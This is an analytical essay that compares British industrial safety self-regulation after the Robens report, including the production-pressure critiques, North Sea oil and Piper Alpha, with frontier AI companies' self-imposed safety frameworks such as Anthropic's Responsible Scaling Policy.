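# Profit and safety in frontier AI companies, compared with critiques of industrial self-regulation in Britain

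## Self-regulation in British workplace safety law and in AI companies

Under self-regulation, those who create a risk set and enforce the detailed rules for managing it, whether or not a legal duty underlies those rules. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and largely regulate themselves on the gravest risks from those models. Each publishes a safety framework, its policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, and its own executives decide whether a model can be released under that policy. Britain chose self-regulation for its factories, building sites and offices half a century earlier. A committee chaired by Lord Robens recommended it in 1972, and Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Sociologists and lawyers objected that firms under pressure to produce would not police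 themselves.

British employers set their own safety rules under a duty in criminal law, and a court could punish them for failing in that duty, whereas AI companies began with voluntary promises. No AI statute backed the first safety framework, which Anthropic published in September 2023, although lawmakers have since built on such documents. The distinction remains relevant inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

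### What the Robens committee found

Barbara Castle, the Labour employment secretary, appointed the committee in May 1970. The historian Christopher Sirrs recounts in *Accidents and Apathy* that reported accidents under the Factories Act had been rising since 1959, and that officials had begun to doubt that more regulation of the old kind would reduce them. Castle's choice of Alfred Robens as chairman was contentious. He had run the nationalised coal industry when a waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people, and the tribunal that investigated the disaster had criticised him severely.

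Work then killed about 1,000 people a year in Britain and injured half a million. In *Safety and Health at Work*, Robens and colleagues (1972) conceded that the long-run record was good, since the death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But they found no clear trend within the 1960s and suspected a plateau.

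The committee put much of the blame on the law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations governed safety at work, and in England five government departments, seven inspectorates and the local authorities administered them. Rules from 1903 for cutting files by hand were still in force. Parts of the Royal Opera House counted as factories, other parts as shops, and the rest fell outside the safety statutes. The committee used an official estimate that the statutes left out about five million workers; Sirrs, drawing on later official figures, puts the number at eight million.

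Under the Factories Act, a "general objection" to a draft regulation forced a public inquiry, so departments consulted repeatedly to prevent objections. The average regulation took five years from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen.

The committee thought that so much detailed law led people to see safety as the inspector's business, and that the resulting apathy was the most important single cause of accidents. It cited figures from 1966, when factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and traced only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. The inspectors doubted that further regulations would have helped. These figures are fair evidence that detailed rules failed to address most accidents, but much weaker evidence of apathy, because a count of breaches cannot explain why people were working as they did. The committee's critics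 would answer that production pressure was a better explanation.

The committee may also have been more receptive to one side. In *Why Robens?*, a sympathetic account, Ashton (2022) cites Sirrs's finding that the committee quickly dismissed the trade unions' call for more inspectors and heavier fines, and leaned towards the views of its sponsoring department.

### What it proposed, and what Parliament enacted

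The committee wanted to replace the nine groups of statutes with one Act that opened with a plain statement of general duties. It wanted government to make a detailed regulation only after considering whether a voluntary code of practice would be enough. It argued that codes were quicker to write, easier to revise and could set standards above the legal minimum. But it also accepted that the record on power presses was strong evidence that statutory rules can work. Reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after new regulations were introduced in 1965.

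The committee also proposed a single national safety authority, written safety policies from employers, a duty to consult workers, and inspectors who could order improvements without going to court first. Prosecution would be reserved for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, with much higher maximum fines. The committee insisted that it was "not advocating a slacker approach". Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, mocked the philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety". Ashton replies that Robens intended a formal system, with audits, named responsibilities and a director answerable for the results, and the report supports him.

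Most of this became law in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers machinery, systems of work, the handling of substances, training and supervision. Employers must also write down their safety policy and revise it as appropriate. Section 3 extends the duty to members of the public whom the business may put at risk, and section 6 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to carry out the testing needed to make it safe when properly used.

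The extent of the duty depends mainly on the phrase "reasonably practicable", which the British regulator's guide, HSE's *The law*, explains as balancing the level of risk against the money, time or trouble needed to control it. The owner of a workshop with a dangerous press, for example, has a duty to make the work safe but may choose the guard, the training and the maintenance routine. The owner does not have the final say on whether those choices are good enough. An approved code of practice may describe a suitable guard, and *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), a review by former staff of the regulator, explains that prosecutors can use the code in court as evidence of what the duty required. It adds that the general duties turned the main principles of the common-law duty of care into criminal law.

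The committee wanted companies to publish their accident records in their annual reports. Parliament gave ministers the power to require this, but they never used it, and Parliament repealed it in 1985.

### How a safety framework works

Suppose an AI company fears that a future model could give serious help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the second version of the company's safety framework in October 2024, describes the two parts such a framework needs. The first is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the existing protections are no longer enough. The second is the set of safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches that threshold.

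Staff test whether a model has reached the threshold by giving it tasks in the relevant field and trying to get its best performance, for instance by having it reason step by step or by taking the best of several answers. Without this effort, a test can underestimate a dangerous model's abilities and make it look safe.

If the model is over the line, it needs what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections (the letters stand for AI Safety Level, a scale modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories). On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps the plans it drew up for them in 2024:

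- limits on who may use the model with relaxed settings;
- classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards;
- a procedure for patching "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get round a model's refusals.

Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the safeguards were in place and a follow-up test had confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones.

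Under that version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead. A discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong quotes the procedure. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, the two would share it and the test report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in Anthropic's corporate structure, but this meant informing them rather than asking their permission. The same discussion notes that the policy allowed interim measures if the company could not put the full safeguards in place.

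Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. They add that the frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever rivals do. But it dropped the earlier implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low, and made stronger future safeguards depend more openly on what competitors do. It also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it went ahead. If that reasoning rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other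 developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must now approve the report. Williams and Freund think the trade-off is reasonable on balance, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, whereas an average British factory regulation once took five years. This is the flexibility Robens wanted, except that the company revising the policy is also the one it is meant to restrain.

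### Three claims inside "profit-safety conflict"

People who say that profit conflicts with safety may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

The mildest claim is that safety takes money or time. British law assumes this, since "reasonably practicable" would mean little if precautions were free. Testing the claim in a particular case requires figures for spending, staff hours, days of delay or lost sales, set against the losses that the precaution avoided. Either side may turn out to be larger. The Robens committee put the national cost of accidents and industrial disease at around £200 million a year, and it visited one firm with an elaborate safety programme whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. Some precautions probably pay for themselves, but that seems less likely where most of the harm would fall on strangers, as it would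 if someone used a model to make a weapon. Even when a precaution does take money or time, that doesn't prove misconduct, because the firm may accept the loss. Anthropic presumably accepted such a loss of money or time when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

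A stronger charge is the bias claim, that commercial pressure distorts judgments about safety. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or being insincere, as when someone with a launch date to meet interprets an ambiguous result in the way that lets the launch go ahead. The Robens committee came close to this claim when it warned that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers lower down stayed "preoccupied exclusively with production problems", but it treated this as a failure of leadership and organisation.

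Safety frameworks leave plenty of room for such bias. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". According to Williams and Freund, one of the company's arguments for version 3.0 of its policy was that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, since costly safeguards or even a pause would follow.

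However, an incentive to release a model does not by itself show that a company's assessments are biased. Evidence of bias would include errors that consistently favour release, different verdicts on the same test results from people with and without a stake in the launch, or assessments that soften as a deadline approaches. A single decision, favourable or not, proves very little. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI-research threshold, a determination that Zinner (2026) examines in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, having said a day earlier that its newest released model probably fell short. But version 3.0 of its policy had already made crossing the threshold less burdensome, so we cannot infer from the announcement how the company would have judged under the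 older policy.

The most serious accusation is the override claim, that a firm accepted a safety rule and then set it aside because of commercial pressure. It also requires the most proof: the rule as it stood at the time, an action that broke it, and some reason to think that commercial pressure was the cause. Robens and colleagues doubted that such pressure was a common cause. They thought most offences came from carelessness, oversight, poor supervision, or a lack of knowledge or means.

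Anthropic's review of its own conduct in its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, reported that the company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some of its tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The review does not link these breaches to commercial pressure. Anthropic said that staff had used the extra days to improve the tests, which, if true, means they were not rushing, and it judged the risk from all the lapses to be minimal.

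It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months. A company that controls its own rule can change it before breaking it, so pressure may affect the company's conduct without causing a breach. Evidence of that pressure then has to come from what the old wording would have required, when the company changed it, and what it was about to release. A British factory owner could also rewrite the firm's safety policy, as the 1974 Act expected, but could not rewrite section 2 of the Act.

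## The claim that production pressure, not apathy, causes accidents

Robens was content to leave so much to the factory owner because he and his committee thought that apathy was the main cause of accidents and that employers and workers shared an interest in safety. Sociologists and campaigners attacked both beliefs soon after the Robens report came out. They argued that people who knew the safe way to work took risks because production pressure left them little choice.

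### Apathy as a cause

Robens and colleagues argued that serious accidents are so rare in any one person's working life that people don't learn from experience to take care. They did not think that managers or workers were callous. People learn even less from industrial diseases, which appear long after the exposure. Someone therefore has to create awareness deliberately, and the committee feared that a mass of detailed law reduced it.

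Factory inspectors had held similar views for years. Falls, lifting injuries, mishaps with hand tools and collisions with objects accounted for almost two thirds of reported factory accidents in 1962. Sirrs's *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* quotes a chief inspector's remark that no law stops a man "dropping something on another man's head". This view drew on "human factor" models that psychologists and safety engineers had developed earlier in the century, in which accidents were mainly the worker's fault.

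Some critics have accused the committee of blaming the worker too, which is only partly fair. Sirrs points out that the committee held managers at least as responsible, and Ashton cites its statement that employers "must first look to their own attitudes". But Ashton also quotes Robens, who wrote in *Human Engineering* (1970) that the incapacitated man was "very often" responsible for his own tragedy.

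A better objection is that apathy explains very little, because it leaves open why managers neglect safety. Employers' conduct in the 1960s doesn't look like simple inattention. Sirrs describes government surveys in 1962 and 1964 which found that employers failed to report about 40 per cent of the accidents they were legally required to report. The largest firms had fewer joint safety committees in 1964 than in 1956, despite official encouragement. In 1966 the government threatened to make such committees compulsory, and the number across industry rose from 5,826 to 9,847 in three years. A committee on paper may not do much, but employers' quick response to the threat suggests that their earlier neglect was more a judgment about costs than indifference.

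### A shared interest in safety

The committee saw a greater "identity of interests" between employers and workers over safety than over other matters. *A deadly consensus* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010) quotes and attacks this premise. The committee's reasoning was that accidents harm employers too, because they stop the line, damage machines and take away trained workers. In 1967 officials estimated that Britain lost ten times as many working days to injuries and industrial disease as to strikes. The committee also cited Esso's Fawley site and British Leyland's Longbridge site, where accidents had fallen dramatically after the company introduced a planned safety programme. It complained that too few firms had tried to work out what their accidents cost them.

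Patrick Kinnersly, who published *The Hazards of Work* in 1973, called the shared interest of employers and workers in safety "a dangerous myth". His objection can hold even if accidents do cost firms money by stopping lines and damaging machines. Suppose a £1,000 guard would prevent an injury that would cost the firm £600 in lost output and cost the worker and everyone else £2,000. The firm and the worker would both prefer that the injury didn't happen, but the firm saves £400 by doing without the guard. Their interests coincide only for precautions that cost the firm less than its own share of the loss.

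Fines could in principle close that gap, but in the early 1970s they were far too rare and too small to do so. *Safety or Profit* (Housden, 1974) reports, from a pamphlet of the same name, that fewer than 1 per cent of accidents led to a prosecution and that the average fine was £40. An accident therefore cost an employer, on average, less than 40 pence in fines.

### Nichols and Armstrong's factory

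*Safety or Profit* (Nichols and Armstrong, 1973), a pamphlet by two Bristol sociologists, contains the most direct attack on the apathy premise. Nichols and Armstrong chose a firm where apathy should have been hard to find. Housden, who reviewed the pamphlet for the magazine *International Socialism*, describes a large company that had plenty of accidents despite its "progressive" management, well-developed safety organisation and workers who cared about safety.

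Nichols and Armstrong examined five typical accidents, largely in the workers' own words, and traced each injury to the constant pressure for production. Workers had broken safety rules to keep production going, while managers continued to formally require them to follow those rules. The committee had put great faith in well-trained supervisors, but Nichols and Armstrong replied that foremen had deliberately distanced themselves from the workers, who were the only people able to resist the pressure.

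The choice of firm was a good one, because if such accidents happen where hardly anyone is apathetic, apathy can't be a necessary cause. But five accidents at one company can't show what share of all accidents comes from production pressure. Workers who have broken a rule also have a reason to mention the pressure they were under, just as managers have a reason to mention carelessness. And to know whether pressure raised the risk, we would need to know how often people worked under the same pressure without getting hurt. Housden thought the five cases had finally disposed of the apathy theory, but they were too little evidence for that.

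### From output target to blame

Suppose a workshop has to press 400 parts by the end of a shift. The written rule tells the operator to switch off the press before clearing a jam, which takes four minutes. On a bad day the press jams fifteen times, so following the rule takes an hour, and nobody allowed for that hour when setting the target.

The operator starts reaching in while the press is running, which takes a few seconds. The foreman, who is responsible for the 400 parts, sees this and says nothing. No manager has told anyone to break the rule against reaching in. But operators who follow it fall behind and have to explain why, and nobody complains when they ignore it.

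Operators who take a shortcut to meet a production target are usually not hurt. Robens used the rarity of accidents to explain apathy, but it supports the critics' argument equally well, because every uneventful shift makes the shortcut seem safer and new operators learn it as the normal method. Eventually a press closes on someone's hand. An investigator compares what the operator did with the written rule, finds a breach and records carelessness. The investigator has no reason to mention the target, since setting it broke no rule. The firm repeats the training but keeps the target of 400 parts per shift.

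This is the override claim in a form that leaves very little evidence, because the firm has set aside its own rule without anyone giving an order. If many accidents happen this way, official records will overstate carelessness. Inspectors who watched building sites in 1966 attributed most accidents to habits of work, untidiness and human error, but a critic would ask who set the pace people were working at when they formed those habits. People can accept this mechanism without sharing the critics' politics. Safe Work Australia, a government body, has called for a rethink of how employers design work, to remove "pressures that lead to risk taking and rule breaking".

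### Whether injuries follow the pace of work

If the critics are right, injuries should increase when firms push their workers harder. Nichols addressed this question in *Labour Intensification, Work Injuries, and the Measurement of Percentage Utilisation of Labour* (1991) and later wrote a book on injury at work, *The Sociology of Industrial Injury* (1997). A statistical test needs figures over time for both injuries and how intensively people are working, and both are difficult to measure accurately.

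The injury figures depend on employers reporting injuries. In 1964 reported factory accidents jumped by almost a third to 268,648, the highest figure since the Second World War. Production was growing, which fits the critics' argument. But reporting had also improved, and the winter of 1962–63 had been severe, so Sirrs treats the cause as unknown.

Better evidence comes from a 2005 study by the Warwick Institute for Employment Research, commissioned by HSE, the British regulator. *What difference did Robens make?* (Spence, 2022) reports the study's finding that the rate of major injuries rose in booms and fell in recessions, as the critics predict. The study, however, linked this pattern to changes in the number of new recruits, who presumably know the job and its dangers less well. A critic could answer that production pressure leads companies to put new recruits on busy lines. That may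 be true, but the remedy would then include better training and supervision, which the Robens committee wanted anyway.

Differences between firms are harder for the critics to explain. Sirrs notes that by the 1960s the statistics showed stark discrepancies between the accident records of firms in the same industry. These firms presumably face similar prices and customers, so market pressure can't explain all of the difference. Management must matter a good deal, if only because managers decide how much of that pressure to pass on to the shop floor. These discrepancies are probably the best evidence for Robens's side of the argument.

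The law changed little after 1974. *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988), by Sandra Dawson, Paul Willman and colleagues, which Sirrs quotes, described it as "a relatively stable framework" in a turbulent period. This stability helps in testing the critics' claim, because a new statute is unlikely to explain later changes in injury rates, although changes in how strictly inspectors enforced the existing law could.

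Tombs and Whyte concentrate on that possibility. They argue that self-regulation works only if trade unions inside the firm and inspectors outside it put pressure on employers who fall short. If either weakens, self-regulation can become deregulation without Parliament repealing anything. They examined twelve years of enforcement figures, mostly HSE's own, including the first eleven years of the Labour government elected in 1997. They found "a virtual collapse of formal enforcement", which they blamed on political pressure and a shortage of resources. They also objected to a 2000 government strategy that gave employers an online "ready reckoner" for working out the cost of accidents, because it presented a legal duty as a business calculation.

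Their figures are good evidence that a government can let enforcement of an Act decline while the Act stays in force. They are much weaker evidence that more workers died as a result, since the rate of fatal injuries kept falling until about 2010. It might have fallen faster with more inspection, but showing that would require a comparison with similar workplaces where inspection had not declined.

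### The fall in deaths after 1974

Defenders of the Robens system first point to the fall in workplace deaths. The BBC's *How 1960s tragedies triggered a life-saving law* gives 651 deaths in 1974 and 135 in 2023. Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, took account of growth in the workforce and found that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8 per cent a year. This counts against the early critics Nichols and Armstrong, who, according to Housden, had argued that Robens's approach would loosen the limits on production pressure and so raise the accident rate.

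Deaths were already falling before the Act. Spence calculates that they fell by 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970, so the figures for deaths show little sign of the plateau that worried the committee. If that trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would have fallen by about 80 per cent. The figures for non-fatal injuries support Robens better. These injuries rose by 1.2 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell by 4 per cent a year from 1986/87, although the 1960s figure comes from a decade when employers left many accidents unreported.

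Other industrial countries also saw large falls in their rates of fatal injury, as Spence's comparison shows.

| Country | Period | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1974 to 2019/20 | 88% | 4.8% |
| Poland | 1975 to 2015 | 84% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 1985 to 2018 | 77% | 4.6% |
| Spain | 1980 to 2019 | 81% | 4.5% |
| France | 1974 to 2015 | 84% | 4.4% |
| Japan | 1979 to 2020 | 82% | 4.2% |
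| Germany | 1990 to 2015 | 82% | 7.2% |
| United States | 1992 to 2018 | 24% | 1.1% |

Britain did well, but not much better than France or Poland. Spence assumed, without examining their laws, that none of the other countries had a system like Britain's. The assumption is doubtful for Canada, since Tombs and Whyte note that the Robens report became a model for legislation there.

The current level of risk gives the defenders more support. In 2018 the United Kingdom had 0.61 fatal injuries per 100,000 employees, compared with a European Union average of 1.17, with both figures adjusted for differences in each country's mix of industries. But some of that lead may predate the Act, because the Robens committee thought in 1972 that Britain compared well with most other industrial nations.

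### How much of the fall came from the decline of dangerous industries

In the late 1960s, about 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying, roughly as many as died in all jobs in Britain in the late 2010s. Manufacturing's share of workers fell from 26.9 per cent in 1974 to 7.6 per cent by 2016, while the share in services rose from 60.8 to 83.6 per cent. Many people would have moved to safer work even if no workplace had become safer.

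The Warwick study estimated how much this movement out of dangerous jobs reduced injuries. Between 1986 and 2003 the rates of major injuries, and of injuries that kept people off work for more than three days, fell by about a third. Changes in the jobs people did would alone have produced a fall of about 20 per cent. So the decline of dangerous jobs explains about 60 per cent of the fall, and everything else, including better management, better machines and the law, accounts for the remaining 40 per cent. Spence expects the finding to hold for the longer period too. But it covers non-fatal injuries, so one can't simply apply the 60 per cent figure to the fall in deaths, part of which may also come from better emergency medicine.

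The change in industries doesn't remove the case for Robens altogether, because Japan and Germany went through similar changes. Construction would be a cleaner test because it is dangerous and its share of employment fell only from 7.4 to 6.5 per cent. This is partly why Spence recommends studying it separately.

Fatal injury figures exclude most deaths caused by work. The British Safety Council's *How Robens super-charged the safety system* puts deaths from work-related lung disease at 14,000 a year. HSE reports that deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, rose about tenfold between 1974 and 2012. Its *Historical picture* attributes them largely to past exposures, so they are a poor measure of how well the Act has worked. Stress is more relevant to the critics' case, since one would expect it to be the most direct harm from production pressure. The rate of work-related stress,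 depression or anxiety reported in surveys rose by 131 per cent between 1990 and 2019/20, though Spence warns that people have become more willing to report it.

Writers looking back after fifty years have reached different verdicts. Spence credits the Robens system "in part" with the improvement in safety, especially for non-fatal injuries, but gives no overall verdict on health. Ashton, Eves and colleagues, the former HSE officials behind the series that includes Spence's paper, acknowledge in *Reflections on Robens* that critics have called the philosophy naive and misconceived. Payne (2022), in *Lessons in safety*, calls the Act ground-breaking and urges readers never to stop being "starry eyed" about safety and health. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* is less enthusiastic and concedes that employers and workers haven't always shared interests.

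*Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure* makes the harshest criticism, arguing that the state has been unwilling to protect workers adequately. In a review of the book, Brodie (2025) found this convincing but added that it would be remarkable if a system needed no reform after half a century.

Hill (2023), in *The Industrial Fatality in Post-Robens Britain*, studied individual disasters and concluded that modern industrial deaths are foreseeable and preventable. She interviewed a union branch secretary from Hickson and Welch, where an accident in 1992 killed five people. He said that he and his colleagues had thought their safety was good, but "you can't be good when five people are dead". The remark recalls the well-organised company that Nichols and Armstrong studied. Still, even if a death was preventable, production pressure may not be the reason nobody prevented it.

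### The critics' argument in premises

As a case for stronger control from outside the firm, the critics' argument needs six premises. Five are empirical and one is moral.

1. **Managers are under continual pressure to produce.** This is an empirical claim, and evidence that managers in ordinary firms lose nothing by missing their targets would refute it. The committee more or less accepted it when it worried about managers who thought only of production.

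2. **Working safely sometimes costs a firm more than it saves.** This is also empirical. To refute it, one would have to show that every precaution the law requires pays for itself. Fawley and Longbridge suggest only that some safety programmes do.

3. **Managers tolerate shortcuts that keep production going.** Nichols and Armstrong's five accidents support this empirical claim at one company. Records showing that foremen stop unsafe work just as often when they are behind schedule as when they are ahead would count heavily against it.

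4. **Such shortcuts cause more injuries than apathy does.** The quarrel with Robens depends on this empirical premise, and the evidence for it is thin. It would fail if injury rates did not rise with the pace of work once researchers had allowed for new recruits, longer hours and changes in reporting.

5. **An employer should not save money by leaving other people to bear the cost of injuries.** This is a moral premise, so no injury statistics could refute it. Robens would probably have agreed with much of it, since he wanted the law to state employers' duties plainly.

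6. **Outside enforcement prevents injuries that firms left to themselves would allow.** The fall in power-press accidents after the 1965 regulations supports this empirical claim. It would fail if similar firms had the same injury rates with and without inspection. It also requires a state that is willing to slow production down, which W. G. Carson argued that Britain was not when it wanted North Sea oil.

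## Speed and safety in North Sea oil

By the early 1980s just over 100 people had died working in the British sector of the North Sea. In *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982), the sociologist W. G. Carson blamed the "political economy of speed" for these deaths. He argued that the British state and the oil companies both wanted to extract the oil quickly, and that neither had much reason to let safety law slow them down. Carson traced the pressure for production to the national balance of payments, while Nichols and Armstrong had looked for it on the factory floor.

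### Why the state was in a hurry

In the early 1970s Britain was paying more to other countries than it earned from them, and imported oil was about to make this much worse. The price of Arabian Light, the crude to which OPEC tied its other prices, rose from $1.80 a barrel to $11.65 by December 1973. North Sea oil would cut the import bill and bring in foreign currency. *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte, 1999), a doctoral thesis that builds on Carson's work, explains that London's banks could have financed steady development of the fields, but not the faster development ministers wanted. The government therefore depended on multinational oil companies and the American banks behind them. Dick Mabon, an energy minister in the late 1970s, later said that producing two million barrels a day by 1980 had been "like a wartime objective".

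The hurry made licences cheap. Under an Act of 1964 the government divided the seabed into blocks of about 100 square miles and allocated them to companies at its discretion. In the licensing round of 1971–72 it received £2.7 million for 267 blocks, or about £10,000 each. An experimental auction of 15 blocks raised £37 million, or about £2.5 million each. Companies presumably bid most where they expected to find oil, so auctioning every block would have raised less per block, but the gap is still enormous. The licences ran for 46 years, and the government could not change their terms. Companies could also set losses made in other countries against their British tax.

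A government can charge little for licences and still inspect strictly, so cheap licences alone don't prove that the state neglected safety. Carson linked the two through the companies' bargaining power. Officials negotiated the safety rules with companies whose money and expertise they needed, and the companies negotiated as a group through the UK Offshore Operators Association. Carson also found that the industry repeatedly warned of falling investment or drilling during the 1970s, often just as the government was planning a new tax or control.

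Whyte thinks it too crude to say that the government simply gave in. In 1975 Labour ministers introduced a petroleum tax, set up a state oil company and took powers to limit production. A BP director admitted around this time that the company had invested so much it would be "too late to stop even if we wanted to". But ministers soon promised the companies not to use the powers over production. Ministers seem to have had more leverage than they used. If so, the state bears more responsibility for the haste than if the companies had left it no choice.

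### A ministry with two jobs

Offshore safety law developed separately from the law for factories. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) starts that history with the Sea Gem, a platform that collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 workers. Parliament gave offshore installations their own Act in 1971. The government extended the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act to the North Sea in 1977, but without the onshore rules on union safety representatives and hazardous substances. Under an agency agreement, a division of the Department of Energy inspected the platforms instead of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), so the ministry trying to speed up production also policed safety.

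The companies defended this arrangement by arguing that offshore work was a distinct technology, which only people who knew it could regulate. Carson, who had studied the early factory inspectorate, thought the argument was an old one. Factory owners during industrialisation had also said that outsiders did not understand their machines and that strict enforcement would damage the economy.

When the same ministry promotes and regulates oil production, an inspector who orders a platform to stop for repairs delays oil that colleagues are trying to bring ashore. This conflict can make inspectors lenient without anyone telling them to be. Carson called the result "the institutionalisation of tolerance", meaning that the regulatory system had come to accept an abnormal number of deaths. He pointed to gaps in the law, an alarming shortage of staff and a general reluctance to enforce existing rules.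 Governments that hope to profit from AI while also regulating it may face a similar conflict.

In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed the arrangement. Most of its members wanted to leave safety with the ministry, a minority wanted to give it to HSE, and the government followed the majority. Ten years later the two main parties were still arguing about the ministry's record on safety, according to Hansard (1990), Parliament's official record. Labour's Frank Dobson said that in 1988 the ministry had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were vacant. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that the ministry faced stiff competition for people with the right skills. The two men were evidently counting different staff. Carson's theory predicts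 a shortage of inspectors, but even a ministry that wholeheartedly wanted more of them might have been short because oil companies paid better.

### How dangerous the work was

Carson compared the risk of death on offshore installations with the risk in the most dangerous industries on land, and made a separate comparison for divers. Readers can check his figures for divers against Hansard (1978), which gives an official rate of 7 deaths per 1,000 North Sea divers in 1976, along with rates for construction and mining.

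| Onshore industry | Offshore installations (Carson) | Divers (Carson) | Divers (official figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | about 11 times higher | 50 times higher | 39 times higher |
| Mining | nearly 9 times higher | 38 times higher | 28 times higher |
| Quarrying | nearly 6 times higher | 26 times higher | no figure |

The official figures give lower ratios than Carson's, but they still suggest that diving was dangerous. The minister who supplied them warned that direct comparisons could mislead, because divers work intermittently. The numbers are also small enough for one accident to change the rate for a whole occupation sharply. According to Hansard (1974), the death rate among trawlermen rose from 2.90 per 1,000 in 1973 to 11.45 in the first ten months of 1974, mainly because the trawler Gaul sank with 36 men. According to the same parliamentary answer, the government had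 no precisely comparable rates for divers, trawlermen and miners. Carson treated such gaps as evidence in themselves. He thought the offshore figures did not match the onshore ones because officials had let offshore safety be administered separately.

His choice of comparisons also matters. The offshore death rate was eleven times that of construction, or about 2 per 1,000 workers a year, but this was below the official rate of 3.16 for deep-sea trawling. That gives some support to the industry's view that the danger came from the sea itself. But trawler crews were presumably also under pressure to come home with a full catch, so the comparison can't show how much of the danger came from haste.

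### Ordinary accidents

Carson went through the reports of inquiries into fatal accidents and found that the vast majority had fairly conventional causes, such as poor maintenance, bad communication, weak supervision and shortcuts that people took under pressure. The same causes turn up in accident reports from factories and building sites. His findings went against the popular explanation, which suited the industry, that deaths were unavoidable when people worked "at the very frontiers of technology" in terrible conditions.

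Later official figures fit this reasonably well. Hansard (1983) lists 41 serious offshore accidents in 1982, including 12 in maintenance and 11 in drilling. Diving, the most exotic of the jobs, accounted for seven serious accidents and no deaths that year.

Cold, wind and distance from a hospital could raise the death rate in the North Sea even if every accident had a familiar cause. A man who slips on a wet ladder in a factory yard may break an ankle, while one who slips on an oil rig may fall into the sea and drown. Still, if the causes were familiar, so were many of the remedies, and this is the strongest part of Carson's case. It is harder to establish whether companies neglected those remedies out of haste, because an accident report can record that a precaution was missing without explaining why.

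Carson recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to HSE and giving offshore workers the safety representatives that workers on land already had. The government did neither until after Piper Alpha.

### Piper Alpha

The American company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, a hub about 110 miles from Aberdeen, connected by pipelines to other platforms. Occidental had designed it for a peak of 250,000 barrels of oil a day, but by 1979 it was producing 320,000. Equipment added over the years made the platform so heavy that, according to Whyte, Occidental rejected fireproofing because the structure could not have carried it. The decision is strong evidence for the critics, because expanding output had ruled out an important safeguard long before the disaster.

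By 1988, however, the political economy of speed no longer explained much, because Britain had been self-sufficient in oil since 1980 and Piper Alpha's output had fallen to 130,000 barrels a day. The pressure now came from costs. The oil price had dropped from $30 a barrel in November 1985 to $10 the following April, companies had cut their budgets by 30 to 40 per cent, and Occidental had reduced Piper Alpha's maintenance programme in successive years.

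On 6 July 1988 the platform kept producing while a great deal of other work was under way. The National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) lists drilling, the installation of a new riser (a vertical pipe connecting the platform to the seabed), structural alterations, maintenance on gas lines and diving at night. A platform relies on its permit-to-work system to keep such jobs from endangering one another. Before a job starts, the people running the plant issue a permit listing the equipment that is out of use, and they should not restart that equipment until they know the job is finished.

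The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses the findings of the public inquiry, explains how the system failed. Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid made of light hydrocarbons such as propane. The day shift had taken one pump out of service under two permits, one to repair the pump and one to test its relief valve. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a metal blank in its place. The job was unfinished at the end of the shift and was left for the next day to avoid overtime. The supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room without telling the operators the status of the work. Neither permit referred to the other, and the two were probably filed in different places. At the handover, the day shift told the night shift about the pump but not about the missing valve.

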